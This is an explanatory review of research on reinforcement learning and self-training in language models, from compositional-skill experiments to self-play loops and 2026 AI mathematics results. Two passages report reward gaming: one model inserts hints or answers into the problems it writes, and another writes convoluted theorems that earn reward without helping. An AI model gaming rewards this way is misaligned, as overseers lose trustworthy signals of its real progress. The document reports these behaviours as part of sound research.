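The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In a related run, B made up only 0.1% of pretraining but included problems of every depth, and reinforcement learning on A alone improved results on B. In this pretraining set, 1% is 100 million tokens, while in a set of 10 trillion tokens it would be 100 billion. If the number of examples matters more than their share, a model trained on that much data could need a far smaller percentage.

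Zhang, Neubig and Yue also divided a fixed amount of computing power between reinforcement learning and "mid-training", here next-word training on written solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points, and the best combinations used most of the computing power for reinforcement learning. The written solutions gave the model outside knowledge, but only for problems with up to 14 operations. The model had to learn to solve longer problems, with up to 20 operations, by itself.

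### Combining two known functions

Composition, or combining skills that a model has only used separately, is a better candidate for a new ability than doing more of the same. It can meet both of the practical definitions from earlier, by making unsolved problems reachable and by carrying over to unfamiliar ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested it with functions that change strings of letters. (This is a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who studied overtraining, so the first author's full name appears from here on.)

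Let g remove repeated neighbouring letters, and let f add a string's mirror image to its end. Both are among the functions in the study. For x = aab:

g(x) = ab, so f(g(x)) = abba

f(x) = aabbaa, so g(f(x)) = aba

A model can compute f and g perfectly when given each separately and still get f(g(x)) wrong, because it skips one of them or applies them in the wrong order.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already tuned model, under names such as func_16. The model first wrote worked answers with the function definitions provided. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it learned to remember what each name meant. Next, they split the functions into two sets, had the model practise combinations from one, and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had therefore learned every function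 in the test but had never practised combining those functions.

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If the model also knew how to combine functions and its errors were independent, it should have solved about 81% of pairs. It solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no combinations of three, so most of its failures came from not knowing how to combine functions.

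Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions taught the model to combine them. Accuracy rose to 64% on pairs, from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although training never included more than two. On combinations of five, a model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs led its starting model by 4 points with one sample and by about 25 points with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve within a few tries, the lead shrank as the number of samples grew, as it did in the maths comparisons. Lifan Yuan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark made up mostly of problems within the base model's reach can hide a new skill.

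The types of error also changed. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for example by applying only one function. After training on pairs of functions, none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues used. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and adding pairs of functions raised it to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

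These results don't show that the model had never known how to combine functions. Llama's pretraining included computer code, where nested function calls are common. The fine-tuning that taught the 25 functions used about 116,000 examples, each with a single function, which may have taught the model to stop after one. Reinforcement learning on pairs could then have restored the earlier ability. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, argue more generally that starting from a large pretrained model makes it hard to distinguish learning to combine from strengthening an existing pattern.

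### Learning the parts before the whole

Cheng and colleagues studied a combination closer to everyday use, in which the model has to join a fact it remembers to one given in the prompt. They wrote biographies for thousands of invented people. A question might be about the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who her partner is and what he does.

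They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions that needed only memory and questions that needed only the prompt, and another copy on questions that needed both. The table shows accuracy on questions that need both, before any reinforcement learning. A "path" is a sequence of relations, such as business partner and then occupation.

| Fine-tuned on | Familiar paths | New paths, familiar relations | Paths with an unpractised relation |
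|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The second copy performed much better, but only on relations it had been trained on. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then nearly doubled accuracy on all three kinds of question for the copy with separate skills, but had almost no effect on the other copy.

The different starting scores don't explain this. Cheng and colleagues trained further copies on only a tenth or a fifth of the combined questions, so that they began reinforcement learning at about the same accuracy as the copy with separate skills. These copies still gained very little. Copies that had learned only one of the two skills gained somewhat more, but fell well short of the copy that had learned both separately.

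For the copy that had learned the skills separately, the version with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the version without it up to 512 samples per question. For the copy that had learned from combined questions, the version without reinforcement learning caught up by 32 samples. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates a new skill when the model has mastered the skills that make it up, and otherwise only amplifies existing skills.

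The first half of that conclusion is a little strong, because the copy with separate skills could sometimes combine them before reinforcement learning, answering between a quarter and a third of the combined questions. The second half may have another explanation. Aphale and Liu found that heavy fine-tuning can leave too little of the variety that reinforcement learning needs, and a copy drilled on combined questions may have lost the alternatives it needed to explore.

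### Choosing between strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model knew as well as which facts. They used arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10, so 9 × 4 gives 3 instead of 36. They also replaced the numbers in each problem with arbitrary symbols, which makes it harder for a model to rely on ordinary arithmetic from pretraining.

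There are two kinds of problem. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations, and the model must find the result. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result, and the model must find the starting number. There are two strategies for solving them. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation but requires solving an equation for inversion. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first, which is easy for inversion but awkward for evaluation.

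Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 examples with two to five operations. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of the two, regardless of problem type. All three reached about 80% accuracy on problems of that length. The researchers then applied the same reinforcement learning with GRPO to each version, using either easy problems with two to five operations or hard ones with six to nine. The table shows pass@1 on the hard problems.

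| Strategies taught | After fine-tuning | After RL on easy problems | After RL on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The versions with one strategy stalled because they mastered only the kind of problem that suited their strategy. After training on hard problems, the forward-only version solved 99% of evaluation problems and 11% of inversion problems. The backward-only version solved 96% of inversion problems and 12% of evaluation problems. Random guessing among the 11 possible answers gives 9%, so both versions did little better than chance on the problems that didn't suit their strategy.

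The version with two strategies learned which one to use for each problem within about 40 training steps. This process, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection, accounted for most of the gain. A slower process, strategy improvement, made each strategy more reliable on long problems. In the backward-only version, where improvement can be seen separately from selection, accuracy on hard inversion problems rose from 39% to 96%. Training on easy problems produced selection but not strategy improvement, which fits the finding that training problems need to be harder than the ones a model has already mastered.

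Selection can also look like the growth of a new behaviour. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, forward reasoning rose to about 90% of the model's solutions because it was the right choice for those problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that something similar explains why models backtrack and check their work more after reinforcement learning.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning never produced a strategy that was missing from the fine-tuning data. With a 9% chance of guessing right, more than half of all groups of eight samples contain at least one success, so lack of reward doesn't explain this result. But those successes come from luck, so rewarding them doesn't favour any particular method or give the model a useful signal.

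The experiment also made it hard for models to find new strategies. Fine-tuning repeated the same 2,048 examples up to 20 times, and for the single-strategy versions those examples were all in one style. A penalty then discouraged the models from drifting away from their fine-tuned behavior. A model with more varied behavior might find a second strategy where these did not.

In a last experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several small problems together, with each answer feeding into the next problem. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Accuracy on these chains rose substantially if the fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains. Without them it didn't rise at all, even though the model could solve the separate parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Lifan Yuan and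 colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without such examples.

### What the models practised

Some of this conflict arises because the studies used different problems for reinforcement learning. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier maths study that shares several researchers with the Manufactoria study, trained models on two skills separately and tested them on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but in almost all cases the gains didn't carry over to the combined problems. On problems that needed a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero. Lifan Yuan and colleagues point out that *OMEGA*'s training never rewarded combining skills. Their own model failed in the same way when it was trained only on single functions.

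He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of practice directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using tasks on data structures, which are standard ways for a program to store information. In a single-step task, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, it might make the same insertion, then delete the item at position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

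Copies of the already tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct were trained on either single steps or combined tasks, with the same number of training steps for each. Practice on single steps often improved single steps but did little for combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks improved both. The difference grew when a task mixed insertions with deletions, and was largest when the model had to work through separate branches and then merge the results. On these branching tasks, every version was nearly perfect on single steps, but the accuracy of the one trained on single steps fell almost to zero on longer combined tasks. The same pattern appeared in two models from other families on mixed insertions and deletions, and in a small test where Qwen3 had to call several software tools.

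He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with two inequalities. The first is

chance of failing a combined task ≤ C × error rate on single steps

where C measures how poorly the single-step practice covers the situations that come up during a combined task. For a task with T steps, C is at least T. With a 2% error rate and 30 steps, the best possible guarantee is therefore a failure rate of at most 60%. If the errors were independent, the actual rate would be about 45%. When a combined task leads to situations that are rare in single-step practice, C is larger and the guarantee can become useless.

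The second inequality limits how often the model gets the first step wrong. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, the model can't make such mistakes more often than it fails the whole task. A model that fails 10% of combined tasks therefore gets the first step wrong at most 10% of the time. Doing well on combined tasks guarantees competence on similar single steps, but the reverse doesn't hold.

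Practising on combined problems doesn't fully explain the results, though. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used combined problems for reinforcement learning, and their model still learned nothing without seed examples. This may be because they started with chains of three to five parts, whereas Lifan Yuan and colleagues started with pairs. Three parts may have been beyond the edge of competence for a model that had never chained anything. Reinforcement learning on two-part chains would test this, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

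*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) suggests that even tasks combining two operations can be too hard for reinforcement learning to start with. The models wrote short programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. When they had been fine-tuned on single operations, reinforcement learning with GRPO produced no successes on two-operation tasks. Adding 250 two-operation examples to the fine-tuning data raised the share of these tasks solved within 64 samples from zero to 33.6%. GRPO then added only about two percentage points at 64 samples and nothing with 256 or more, and it didn't help with programs of three or four operations.

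Ma and Anand also found that many examples that appear to combine two operations don't help a model learn to combine them, because a single operation gives the same result. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on examples without such shortcuts had a success rate of 18.3% on two-operation tasks, compared with 0.6% when trained on the same number of examples with shortcuts.

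### Where the first combinations come from

The studies also differ in what the models had learned before the experiments. If Llama had seen many functions inside other functions during pretraining, it already had something like the seed examples that Krishnamurthy and colleagues had to supply. Testing this requires control over pretraining, which Abdulsalam and colleagues had.

One study pretrained a small model from scratch on an invented set of rules for rewriting strings. For example, if ae can become c and bc can become a, then bae can be reduced to bc, and bc to a. During pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these, in long random sequences. Reinforcement learning then gave it a long string and rewarded it for reducing the string to a particular letter. The model could use only 256 tokens, too few for even the shortest step-by-step solution to the harder problems. To solve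 those, it had to find shortcuts, such as going directly from bae to a.

The two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, were harder than anything in the model's training. The base model solved none of these problems in 1,024 samples each, while the trained model solved some within 16 samples. Early in training, successful solutions used mostly single steps. Later, most used shortcuts that merged several steps, and the model increasingly reused shortcuts it had already found.

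These problems meet the definition of having become reachable at a limit of 256 tokens. That limit made them hard, so with a higher one the base model might have solved some of them one step at a time. The shortcuts are stronger evidence of a new ability, because they never appeared as single steps in the pretraining data.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then changed the pretraining data. In one version, shrinking steps were about as frequent as before but less often followed one another. The model trained on this version was much slower to develop shortcuts. To develop them quickly, the model needed to have seen shrinking steps in sequence as well as individually. This resembles the need for seed examples, although these sequences were random rather than arranged to solve a problem.

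The same study helps explain why fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers worked so much worse than reinforcement learning for Lifan Yuan and colleagues. (On pairs of functions, it reached 15%, compared with 64%.) The reward in the rewriting task depended only on the format and the final letter, so a sample could contain an invalid step and still succeed. Fine-tuning copies such steps along with the valid ones. GRPO also learns from failures, and its overall push on any kind of step is proportional to

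share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it

Suppose four of eight samples succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so training makes the shortcut less likely. In the experiment, fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning kept them rare and found more valid ones.

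A model could memorise shortcuts between fixed strings, so Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B and logical circuits. Fine-tuning taught the model to remove one part of a circuit at a time. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve circuits too long for that method. On four levels of these circuits, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 samples, whereas before it had rarely solved any in 1,024. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in seven of nine circuits. This shortcut is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. Training had neither shown nor required it, but had required closely related shortcuts.

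### From invented tasks to large models

Only two of these studies controlled everything the model was trained on, and their models are tiny, with at most 100 million parameters. The others added invented material to models whose earlier training data is unknown. A larger model has been trained on many more examples of combining ideas, so it may rarely need seed examples. It may also have fewer useful combinations left to learn. We can't tell from experiments on small models which effect is stronger.

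Some evidence suggests that selection matters in real models too. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compared nine base models with versions trained to reason at length. The researchers built hybrids in which a separate classifier decided when to switch on each of the base model's reasoning mechanisms. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement for versions trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for versions trained by distillation. The gain from reinforcement learning apparently came mostly from better choices about when to use existing mechanisms, much like choosing between forward and backward reasoning, although about a quarter of it remains unexplained.

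None of the experiments shows reinforcement learning creating a basic skill from nothing. Lifan Yuan and colleagues leave open whether it could, but they expect random exploration to be an inefficient way to find a new basic skill. When He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that needed an additional skill, such as handling data with several dimensions, the models improved only modestly.

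It is also unclear what counts as a basic skill outside an invented task. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could count the operations in advance because they built every problem from a graph. We can estimate a large model's edge of competence by drawing samples, but we don't have a list of the skills a failed problem needs, so we can't tell whether the model lacks one of them or has them all and never combines them. Nobody knows the steps for an unsolved problem in mathematics until someone solves it, so we can't learn from these experiments how far a large model could get by combining what it already knows.

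## Many rounds of self-training in games, arithmetic and self-made problems

The improved model from each round writes the samples for the next, so small gains could build on each other. In the ideal calculation described earlier, four rounds raise the success rate from 0.1% to 98%. Real training loops also need problems of the right difficulty for each new version of the model and a way to keep wrong answers out of the training data.

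### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known example of self-training that kept improving a model is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Like the earlier Hex program, it trained a network to imitate a tree search that found better moves than the network alone. The network started with random settings, so its first games were nonsense. For each position, the network gave a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win, and the search used both to explore about 1,600 continuations. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had explored most, and its estimates towards the actual results.

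AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, without seeing any human games. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The random network it started from would not have played one game at that level in any practical number of tries, so self-training clearly created a new ability.

Several features of Go made this possible. The program had the exact rules, so the search could work out the consequences of a move without error. Every game had a clear winner. The program played against itself, which kept its chance of winning near 50%, the most informative level. Each game also took little enough compute that the program could play millions of them.

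When language models write programs or formal proofs, they work under exact rules, and a computer can judge the result by running the program or checking every step of the proof. For maths problems with known answers, a computer can reliably check only the final answer. Most other writing has neither exact rules nor a clear test of success. Generating a sample takes more compute than generating a move in Go, but developers can still generate millions of samples.

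Unlike Go, maths has no opponent that improves along with the model, so somebody has to supply harder problems or the model has to write them. A stronger Go opponent was also always useful practice, because the goal was to beat strong players, but a model can write ever harder maths problems that don't help with anything else.

### Adding longer and longer numbers

In arithmetic, a model can train on steadily harder problems by moving to longer numbers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-million-parameter model on 2 million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The model then answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, trained on its own answers along with the earlier data, and moved on to the next length. Although it was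 never given correct answers to the longer problems, it eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. This works because a model trained on numbers of one length usually gets slightly longer ones right too.

Harder tasks required filtering the model's answers. With numbers written in the usual order, a model trained on up to 10 digits began to fail within a few rounds. Its wrong answers tended to be too short, so Lee and colleagues threw out answers that were clearly shorter than the longest in their batch. Accuracy then stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

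For multiplication, they also trained five copies of the model from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed on it. When one number had five digits and the other six, the copies were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. With both filters, the models went from multiplying five-digit numbers to multiplying nine-digit numbers almost perfectly in 31 rounds. Without filters, the models got only 13.7% of six-digit multiplications right after seven rounds.

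The same approach extended maze-solving from paths of 9 steps to paths of 30. For mazes, agreement among three copies of the model worked about as well as a program that checked each path.

When wrong answers get through the filter, the next model is less accurate and produces worse data for the one after it. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. If each round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits would leave an accuracy of only 43%. The actual model did far better, so it must have learned the general procedure well enough to be unaffected by occasional bad examples.

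The researchers added wrong answers to the training data to test how much error self-training could tolerate. The model's accuracy collapsed only once wrong answers exceeded a certain share of the data. Realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit or a digit that was off by one, did more damage than random numbers. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. However, it didn't correct the mistakes it had trained on, and its accuracy on those problems fell further in later rounds.

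These gains from a model's own answers are large, but they come on tasks where every new problem uses the same procedure as the last. Cheng and colleagues' objection that longer chains only extend an old skill applies here too. Lee and colleagues tested only the model's most likely answer to each problem, so it's unclear how many samples the first model would have needed to add two 100-digit numbers correctly.

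### Self-made problems checked by running code

Outside arithmetic, there is no simple way to set a problem's difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own problems. It starts from one program that returns its input unchanged, and writes new programs with inputs. A computer runs each program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits some example inputs and outputs and also works on hidden ones.

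The same model earns rewards for solving problems and for writing them. If it solves a new problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for writing that problem is

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem that the model solves one time in four therefore gets a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves gets zero. This reward substitutes for an equally matched opponent.

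Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programs. Its average on three coding benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. The gain across maths and code increased with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3B version to 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B. On tasks like those in training, the 3B model levelled off while the larger two kept improving after 200 steps.

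Much of this could still be sharpening. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.9 points in maths to reach 38.4%, but the version its developers had tuned in the usual way already scored 37.0%. Zhao and colleagues also tested only the model's most likely answer to each problem. Their results are good evidence that a model can train without human-written problems, but they don't show much about whether it can solve anything that its base model couldn't solve with many samples.

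### Self-made problems judged by vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside verifier as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If a share p of the answers match the label, the Challenger earns

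reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for repeating itself. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of the ten answers matched the label.

In this design, problems on which the Solver's answers disagree are likely to be at the edge of its ability, but its vote is also least reliable on those problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base over four rounds, and the results when one model played both roles. Another AI model, Gemini, judged whether the labels were correct.

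| Round | Maths average, two models | Correct labels | Maths average, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | – | 42.6% | – |
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. With two models, that round added 5.5 points, the next two together added about one point, and the fourth lost more than two. The Solver trained for only 15 steps in each round, so the early jump looks like the quick gains that other researchers got from training on a single problem or with random rewards.

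Wrong labels are probably only part of the reason for the decline. A 0.6B model got worse after its first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own text also made the model's output less varied.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found evidence for a related weakness in R-Zero. Its penalty compares the wording of problems only within one batch, so the Challenger can return to old problems or give the same one a new story, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues had a separate coding model turn every problem into a short program, then penalised problems whose programs resembled earlier ones. With this change, the 4B model kept improving over five rounds, reaching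 50.7% after three and 52.6% after five.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system that similarly delayed the peak in performance. It records why the Solver makes mistakes and uses that record to guide new problems. Its maths average rose for five rounds to 72.3%, then slipped to 71.4% by the seventh. Without that guidance, the average peaked at 69.5% in the third round. In a comparison run with a simpler filter, the share of correct labels fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth.

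*Tempo-Zero* (2026) compared majority voting with labels from running code on 7,420 questions about videos, with eight samples each. The majority vote would have given the wrong label 52.5% of the time. In 14.8% of cases, all eight samples agreed on the same wrong answer, so requiring complete agreement would not have caught the error. Lee and colleagues' vote was much more reliable, probably because it compared separately trained models on simple tasks.

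An exact verifier doesn't guarantee a better score in the short run. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the same 4B model, Absolute Zero, which has an exact verifier, averaged 46.4% in maths, while R-Zero averaged 49.1%. Absolute Zero practised on programs and R-Zero on maths problems, and that difference may matter more over a few rounds than the quality of the labels.

### Two hundred rounds with a proof checker

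The longest of these runs used formal proofs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write such proofs.

In each round, a Conjecturer writes an easier, related theorem for every theorem the Solver hasn't yet proved. The Solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new theorems for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, which is higher for theorems the Solver proves only occasionally.

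After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than a 671B model from the same family did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the 7B model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes along the way.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more useful. That method left 1,346 theorems unproved after about 1,200 attempts at each, and the loop with self-made theorems proved almost 10% of them (roughly 130). Some of these proofs may be due to luck, since Bailey and colleagues picked theorems that the other method had missed and gave their own loop more attempts. But their loop also beat repeated sampling from the untrained model, and it was still making progress late in the run.

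### Did more problems become reachable?

The score in the Lean experiment counts a theorem as proved if any attempt in any round succeeded. This is similar to pass@k at large k, except that the model changes between attempts, so the score is some evidence about which theorems the models can prove at all. It doesn't show how many the final model could prove by itself. Zhao, Huang and Li and their colleagues reported only single-answer accuracy or averages over 32 samples.

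Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, measured pass@k for k up to 1,024. Their model takes a human-written problem that it sometimes solves, reads one of its own correct solutions, and writes a new problem that should have the same answer, so the original answer key can check answers to both problems. At first, the model earned easy rewards by putting hints or the answer into the new problem. Liang and colleagues then rewarded only new problems that the model solved sometimes but not always.

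One experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an already tuned model, and about 17,000 training problems. Training with self-made problems raised the model's pass@32 on AIME 2024 from 40.2% to 70.8%, while plain RLVR reached 52.5%. On AIME 2025, it rose from 34.6% to 65.2%, while plain RLVR reached 42.4%. The model trained with self-made problems kept its lead on both contests up to 1,024 samples. On MATH-500, the starting model overtook plain RLVR as the number of samples grew but stayed behind the model trained with self-made problems.

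This looks like a real increase in coverage, but it is less impressive because all the training problems had whole-number answers, and the model became biased toward them. Its pass@1 on MATH-500, where many answers take other forms, fell from 82.6% to 75.6%. The same bias would help on AIME, whose answers are all whole numbers.

Liang and colleagues also tried drawing extra samples for hard problems during plain RLVR. Averaged over six difficult benchmarks, pass@32 was 44.6% for plain RLVR, 50.9% with the extra samples and 53.1% with self-made problems. About three-quarters of the gain in pass@32 therefore didn't require self-made problems. Self-made problems made a bigger difference to pass@1, which was 27.9% with them and 21.7% with extra samples.

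### Why some loops keep climbing

The loops that relied on the model's own vote peaked within about five rounds, while the proof-checked loop was still improving after 200. The studies use different models and define a round differently, but the pattern fits the earlier point that the verifier has to stay fixed. A proof checker stays fixed, while a vote gets less accurate as the problems get harder. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a model, its problem-writer and its judge can adapt to each other while scores on independent tests stall.

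But reliable checking isn't enough. Bailey and colleagues kept the proof checker in place while removing other parts of their system one at a time. When the Conjecturer no longer saw the unproved theorems and had no Guide, it wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Harder practice isn't automatically relevant in theorem proving, as it is in Go.

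With only the Guide removed, the Conjecturer eventually learned to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The Solver could prove more of the new theorems than before but made less progress on the original ones. Freezing the Conjecturer prevented this, but the Solver soon mastered everything the Conjecturer wrote.

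The Solver can also stop the loop. Under a different training method, its answers became so alike that it proved each theorem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of theorem, so it stopped learning too.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe when such a loop should keep producing new proofs. They model theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially even if the Conjecturer moves at random from theorem to theorem. The result depends on assumptions about how well a trained prover handles neighbouring theorems, much as the theorem on easy-to-hard training did. Addition problems of increasing length come close to meeting these conditions, because each length is a small step from the last.

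Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a lasting loop also needs a model whose capacity grows and a supply of outside information. Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero and peaked later in R-Zero, which fits the first condition. Even the Lean loop had a good deal of outside information. People supplied the original theorems, another company's model wrote examples to teach the Guide its output format, and the researchers read the generated theorems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to rule out the flaws they found.

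Bailey and colleagues also estimated where their loop would end up by fitting a curve to the share of theorems proved after C attempts:

share = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the number of attempts at which the loop is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The best fit put the ceiling at 67.1%. If that fit is right, about a third of the theorems would remain unproved however long the loop ran. However, a curve of this shape always levels off somewhere, and a few of the theorems may be impossible to prove because they were mistranslated into Lean.

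## What the newest AI systems show

Nearly all published experiments on self-training use small open models, and most of their test problems have known answers. The strongest systems of 2026 are larger, belong to companies that keep the training details private, and solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These systems show what the whole development process can achieve, but it is much harder to tell what self-training contributed.

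### Proofs and puzzles

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, the company's AI model, is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning. Rubinstein ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lucky answers, which made the AIME results hard to interpret, aren't a concern here because a proof checker rejects any proof with a gap.

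OpenAI had released a much broader set of results on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

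*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks these results down. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6% of the original 4,000, and reported special cases for another 27%. At the time, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Only 21% were counterexamples. This matters because trying enough cases can sometimes turn up a counterexample, while a general proof needs an argument that covers every case.

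The best-known result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have since analyzed and explained this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

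ARC-AGI-3 tests a different kind of novelty. It puts a model into small interactive environments, similar to video games, without explaining the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

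### New to mathematics, or new to the model

The new proofs did not appear in any human-written text, so contamination can't explain them, though it may explain some of Qwen's gains on MATH-500. The proofs also show that a model trained on human text can do more than repeat what people have already worked out.

But the dispute about self-training is over whether a trained model can do things its base model can't, and a proof that is new to mathematics may be one that the base model could also produce. Base models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, and one might also combine published ideas into a new proof, if only once in a million tries. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published pass@k at large k for the base models behind these results, so nobody outside the companies knows how often that would happen.

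The proofs seem to draw heavily on existing ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta-function paper proves a new sieve (a technique for counting primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Anthropic says an earlier result by Claude on the zeta function extended the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Alpöge traces the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to an argument that Stepanov developed for a simpler version of the problem.

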